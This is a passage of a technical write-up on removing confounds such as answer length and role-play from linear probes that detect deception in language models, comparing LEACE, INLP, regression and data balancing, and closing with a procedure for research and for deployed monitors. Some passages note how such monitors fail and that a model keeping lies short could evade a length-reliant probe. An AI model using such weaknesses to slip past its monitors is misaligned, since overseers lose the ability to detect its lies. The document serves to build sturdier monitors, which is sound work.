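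Using ordinary regression to regress the presence of a tube out of the X-ray activations, which amounts to Oracle LEACE, made the tube easier for neural networks to detect within each diagnosis. Their AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on unedited activations, depending on the image model. This correction is therefore poorly suited to nonlinear probes when the confound and the target are strongly associated.

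### When a probe chooses what to remove

INLP removes whatever its classifier uses to predict the confound. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this can include the target, even when some coordinates encode only the confound and predict it perfectly. Their proof concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which maximize the gap between the classes. For example, if the confound is length and the examples nearest the boundary include long lies and short honest answers, giving some weight to deception widens the gap between long and short.

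Suppose the length classifier has weights (2, 1), where the second coordinate encodes deception. A long lie has activations (3, 1) and a short lie has activations (−3, 1). Projecting out the classifier's weights moves them to (0.2, −0.4) and (−1, 2), respectively. A probe that reads only the second coordinate gave both lies the same score before the projection, but now rates the long one as honest.

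Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on sentence length, among other variables. The task was to detect whether a sentence contains a number word such as "fifteen", and they lengthened the sentences that contained one. Before applying INLP, they trained a classifier that did not use length, so removing length should not have affected it. But its accuracy fell to 50 percent as INLP continued, and fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated.

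Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. When the two labels agreed in 80 percent of cases, accuracy began to drop after a few rounds. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began, so the method had made a clean classifier depend on the variable it was supposed to remove.

LEACE trains no classifier and makes only one pass, so it can't gradually degrade the activations this way. But it can fail the same check. In the constructed example, after LEACE, a clean probe on the second coordinate would read 0.89 times that coordinate minus 0.36 times the length coordinate. This happens because the covariance with length has an entry of 0.8, which reflects the link between length and lying in the training data. One remedy, as in dual-goal tuning, is to compute the covariance from honest answers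 of varied length, which leaves the second coordinate unchanged. This only works if length affects the activations of lies and honest answers in the same way.

### Erasing with a steering direction

Researchers who want to suppress a behavior often compute a difference in means d, scale it to length 1 and remove the component of every activation x that lies along it:

x − (x·d)d

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this projection is a special case of LEACE. If the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates, whitening changes nothing, and their covariance with the concept lies along d. Steps 1 and 4 of LEACE then drop out, leaving the projection.

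Real activations rarely meet these conditions. The projection still makes the covariance zero, so the concept is linearly guarded, but it changes the activations more than necessary. The excess could be large in a model such as Gemma 3, where one coordinate accounts for much of the variance.

The result doesn't apply to steering that adds the same vector to every activation. Such steering shifts long and short answers equally, so the difference between their means doesn't change and a new linear probe can predict length just as well as before. Doubling the subtracted component, x − 2(x·d)d, reverses the covariance instead of removing it. Gaintseva and colleagues use a generalization of this step to replace one concept with another.

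### Has anyone erased length from a deception probe?

It is unclear whether anyone has used LEACE to remove length or format information from the activations a deception probe reads. Von Klinski et al. and Hollinsworth et al. instead controlled confounds by designing or balancing the training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* comes closer, since many of the principal components it dropped appeared to encode surface features. However, its results don't show how much length or format information this removed.

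The dual-goal tuning that Lee and colleagues applied to their brain-scan lie detector is a form of erasure. At full strength, it gives the same scores as removing the covariance direction for selfishness from every scan and leaving the detector's weights unchanged. The detector kept almost all of its limited ability to recognize lies, probably because the covariance came from a game without lies. However, selfishness is not a surface feature, so the result may not carry over to surface confounds.

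The nearest result on erasing length from a language model is in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, where removing the direction that best predicts length made specious claims harder to detect. Those claims were also shorter, so the probe may have relied on length, or the erasure may have removed part of what the probe was meant to detect. Fitting the eraser on plausible claims alone, then scoring long and short claims separately, would help distinguish these explanations. The same test would work for deception, with honest answers in place of plausible claims.

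## The methods compared on one confounded dataset

Nobody appears to have tested all of these corrections on the same deception probe, so the table compares them on the constructed example, in which 90 percent of lies are long and 90 percent of honest answers are short. It gives the exact AUROC of a difference-in-means probe after each correction, assuming unlimited training data.

| Correction | Lies mostly long (as in training) | Length balanced | Lies mostly short |
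|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Discarding answers until length is balanced | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Regression on length alone, scored on the residuals | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| The same weights, scored on the original activations | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Regression on length and deception together | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LEACE fitted on the confounded data | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
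| LEACE fitted on length-balanced data | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Within-class LEACE fitted on the confounded data | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Orthogonalizing against a control task that varies only length | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The score 0.92 recurs because it is the highest a probe can reach without using length. A probe with this score uses only the second coordinate, so its score stays the same however length is distributed. The uncorrected probe scores 0.03 higher on data like the training set and much lower everywhere else.

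Discarding answers can balance the dataset on length, but it removes most of the data. Long lies and short honest answers each make up 45 percent of the dataset, while short lies and long honest answers make up 5 percent each. The researcher has to cut all four groups to the size of the smallest, which leaves 20 percent of the answers. With unlimited data, this loss doesn't hurt the probe. But if the activations also have 4,096 coordinates of pure noise and the researcher starts with 500 answers, the 100 that remain give a probe with an AUROC of about 0.59, whereas 500 answers written to be balanced would give 0.68.

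### Why a corrected score can understate a good probe

Regressing the activations on length alone gives the most misleading number in the table, because the same probe weights score 0.92 on the original activations but only 0.67 on the residuals.

The regression changes the test answers as well as the probe. Because long answers are usually lies, it attributes part of the deception signal to length, subtracting 0.8 from the second coordinate of every long answer and adding 0.8 to that of every short one. The average for long lies falls from 1 to 0.2, and the average for short honest answers rises from −1 to −0.2. Comparisons between these two groups make up 81 percent of all pairs, and the gap between their averages shrinks from 2 to 0.4.

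A paper that reported only the drop from 0.95 to 0.67 would mislead readers into thinking the layer's deception signal is weak, when the signal in the original activations is as strong as before.

Scores can also be too high. When most lies are short, the residuals give 0.98, which is higher than any probe can score here without using length. The edit has added 0.8 to every short answer, so being short now counts as evidence of lying, which happens to raise the score on this test set.

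### The data used to fit an eraser

LEACE fitted on the confounded data gives nearly the same three scores as regression on length alone, because it makes nearly the same subtraction. The regression subtracts 0.8 times the true length from the second coordinate, while LEACE subtracts 0.4 times the first coordinate, which is 0.8 times the length plus some noise.

He and colleagues derived a formula that explains the pattern. Let β be the share of lies among long answers minus the share among short ones, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Let Δ be the distance between lies and honest answers of the same length after erasure, in standard deviations of the score, here 1.86. If the scores are normally distributed and equally spread, the AUROC for each type of pair is

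- Φ(Δ/√2) = 0.91 when both answers have the same length
- Φ((1 − β)·Δ/√2) = 0.60 for a long lie and a short honest answer
- Φ((1 + β)·Δ/√2) = 0.99 for a short lie and a long honest answer

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Weighting these by how often each pair occurs gives 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97, as in the table. The eraser has overcorrected, which hurts the probe on lies that follow the usual pattern and helps it on those that break it.

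Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the loss before erasing anything. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, He and colleagues' estimates from unedited activations differed from the actual loss on pairs that differed in the erased attribute by about 0.003 on average. On the chest X-rays, they predicted a loss of 0.146, but the actual loss was 0.128 because the erasure only partly carried over to new patients.

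Balancing length in the eraser's data changes the covariance with length from (2, 0.8) to (2, 0). LEACE then removes the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The within-class version does the same on the confounded data. The eraser that Holstege and colleagues designed to preserve the task signal doesn't help, because it only rescales the number that LEACE leaves, which gives the same three scores.

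Testing an eraser by predicting the confound across the whole dataset can favor the wrong method. After ordinary LEACE, He and colleagues could predict the presence of a chest tube across all patients with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.857 after the within-class version. The within-class version scores worse only because it leaves the diagnosis intact, and the diagnosis predicts the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was almost equally predictable after either version. A researcher who wants to know whether information about length survives erasure should therefore test for it separately among lies and among honest answers.

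### How idealized the example is

The example has only two informative coordinates, unlimited data, one exactly measurable confound, and effects that are linear and perpendicular. The assumption that the effects are perpendicular makes balancing look better than it otherwise would. Suppose long answers also raise the second coordinate by 0.5 and short ones lower it by 0.5. A difference-in-means probe trained on balanced data still has the weights (0, 2), but the second coordinate now varies with length, so the scores in the three settings become 0.97, 0.90 and 0.79. Orthogonalizing against the control task gives 0.91 in all three, because the control task captures the effect of length on both coordinates.

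The example also exaggerates how much a probe depends on its confound. The nearest comparison on real language models is in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), though its targets were sentiment and occupation instead of deception. Klein trained probes on 2,000 texts in which target and confound agreed in either 90 or 50 percent of cases, then used edits meant to change only the confound. The table shows how far such an edit moved the score of a logistic probe on Qwen2.5 7B, as a fraction of the average gap between the two target classes.

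| Target and confound | 90% agreement | 90%, confound erased | 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service; opinion of the food | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion of a product; first-person wording | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion of a product; negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

In the constructed example, changing an answer's length moves the uncorrected probe's score by 3.2 times the gap between lies and honest answers, about four times the worst figure here. The order of the methods is still informative. Erasing the confound (within each class, in Klein's version) reduced the probe's dependence on it, and training on balanced data of the same size reduced it at least as much in the three cases where the dependence was substantial. Some dependence remained after balancing for the restaurant reviews, where the directions for food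 and service point partly the same way.

The probes depended more on first-person wording than on negation, although in ordinary product reviews negation is more common in negative ones and first-person wording is unrelated to opinion. This suggests that a correlation in the training set matters more than one in ordinary reviews. Two language models screened the edits and often disagreed, so small differences between the figures mean little.

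### A second confound

So far the researcher has known which confound to remove. Now suppose that many of the lies were also told in character, and nobody recorded which ones. A third coordinate encodes role-play as strongly as the first encodes length. Whether an answer is role-played also matches whether it is a lie in 90 percent of cases, and role-play is unrelated to length within the lies and within the honest answers.

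Balancing length, or orthogonalizing against a control task for length, now gives weights of 0 for length, 2 for deception and 3.2 for role-play. The original problem remains, with role-play as the confound instead of length.

| Test data | Uncorrected probe | Probe corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Length balanced | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Role-play balanced | 0.87 | 0.65 |
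| Lies mostly told out of character | 0.66 | 0.19 |

In the first two rows, the corrected probe loses little on the original data, and balancing length no longer affects it. A paper with only these results could truthfully report that it had controlled for length, but the other confound is visible only in the last two rows. Those rows also show that the correction made the probe worse on lies told out of character, because most of those lies were still long and the uncorrected probe could use their length.

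Lee and colleagues compare this situation to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone rather than pregnancy itself. The test works well in the general population but poorly among people with certain cancers that raise the same hormone. More tests on the general population would not reveal this weakness.

Published lie detectors have the same problem. All eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed at least one of the three confound tests. Some of them had a perfect score on another, so a study that ran only one test could have declared them sound. Klein also accepts that a probe that passes a test for one confound may still depend on others.

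A researcher can detect the second confound without identifying it, by using any test set in which it happens to vary. This is the main argument for testing on data from several sources, even after careful correction.

### What each method requires

| Method | Must the confound be named? | Needed for new answers? | Depends on linear effects? | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Yes | No | No | New answers, or enough to discard |
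| Regression on length alone | Yes | Yes, unless only the weights are kept | Yes | Overlap in length between the classes |
| Joint regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far more answers than coordinates |
| LEACE | Yes | No | Yes | A set in which the confound is balanced |
| Within-class LEACE | Yes | No | Yes | Enough exceptions in each class |
| Orthogonalizing | No, but the control task must contain it | No | Yes | A control task without deception |
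| Cross-decoding | No | No | No | A second kind of data in which the confound differs |

The second column shows whether the method needs the confound's value to score a new answer. Unlike the other methods, cross-decoding can expose a confound but not remove it. Orthogonalizing comes closest to handling confounds that nobody has listed, since a control task can contain several. The linear methods can fail if length affects the activations nonlinearly, but balancing the whole distribution of lengths avoids this problem.

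### A study of representation and a monitor

To test whether a layer represents deception, a researcher should balance the data by writing new answers and score the probe on unedited activations, because a low score after regression or erasure is ambiguous.

Corrections are more useful for comparing layers. Lee and colleagues applied theirs to one brain region at a time. After the correction, a region at the back of the brain no longer predicted lying, but the superior frontal gyrus still did. The same comparison across a model's layers would show which layers still carry a deception signal after length is removed.

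To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on the running model. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasures had already changed. This raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase was specific to part-of-speech information.

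A monitor's operator can rely on a confound that also holds in deployment, as Snoek and colleagues accept. In the constructed example, the uncorrected probe is better only if at least 85 percent of lies in deployment are long and 85 percent of honest answers are short. Even then, its advantage is at most a few hundredths of AUROC, and anyone who learns that it relies on length can evade it by keeping lies short.

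The operator also has to choose a threshold, and an AUROC doesn't show what happens there. Suppose each probe may flag 5 percent of the honest answers in the training data:

| | Uncorrected probe | Second coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| Short honest answers flagged | 0.03% | 5% |
| Long honest answers flagged | 50% | 5% |
| Long lies caught | 86% | 64% |
| Short lies caught | 1% | 64% |

On traffic like the training data, the uncorrected probe catches more lies overall (77 percent compared with 64). But it misses nearly every short lie, and in a product whose honest answers are long, it would raise false alarms half of the time. An operator should therefore correct the weights once, before deployment, using balanced data or a control task, neither of which adds any work at run time.

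*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind handled such changes when building probes to detect cyberattack requests. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much. The team instead changed how the probe combines tokens, for example by using only the highest token score so that harmless text could not dilute a short harmful passage. They trained on several kinds of data and chose thresholds using data separate from the final test data. They also sent uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model. This combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

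These probes are meant to detect harmful requests rather than lies, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes transfer to other deployed systems and whether they would withstand a model that tries to evade them, a problem that a deception monitor would face from the start.

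### An ordered procedure

1. Write down what counts as a positive example, such as a false statement, a lie or a misleading truth, and decide whether the probe is for research or monitoring.
2. List the suspected confounds, including the instruction, obedience, role-play and authorship as well as length and format.
3. Write data in which each suspect occurs equally often in both classes, with examples of every important combination. Answers that break the usual pattern are the most valuable.
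4. Keep matched answers in the same fold, and balance the confounds within each fold. Then run the whole analysis with each confound in place of the activations, and with a text-only baseline.
5. Choose the layer and settings on development data in which the confound points the wrong way. Klein found that this lowered the dependence on the confound wherever it had been substantial, at an average cost of at most 0.012 in AUROC. A high score on such data is not sufficient by itself, because a probe that simply treats short answers as lies would also do well.
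6. If the best of many layers is reported, make the chance baseline equally generous. Dingeto shuffled the labels and took the best layer for the shuffled data too.
7. Report the AUROC separately for pairs that share the confound, pairs that follow the usual pattern and pairs that reverse it. If these differ, add balanced data first. If that is impossible, orthogonalize against a control task or use within-class LEACE.
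8. After any correction, test the new weights on unedited activations in which the confound is balanced, and report the score on the corrected activations separately.
9. Test on control tasks without deception and on data from sources that played no part in training, to look for confounds missing from the list. If one turns up, return to step 3 and collect a fresh test set for the next round.
10. For a monitor, set the threshold on realistic traffic and report false alarms and missed lies for each length and format. For a claim about what the model uses, intervene on the activations and compare the effect with that of random directions.
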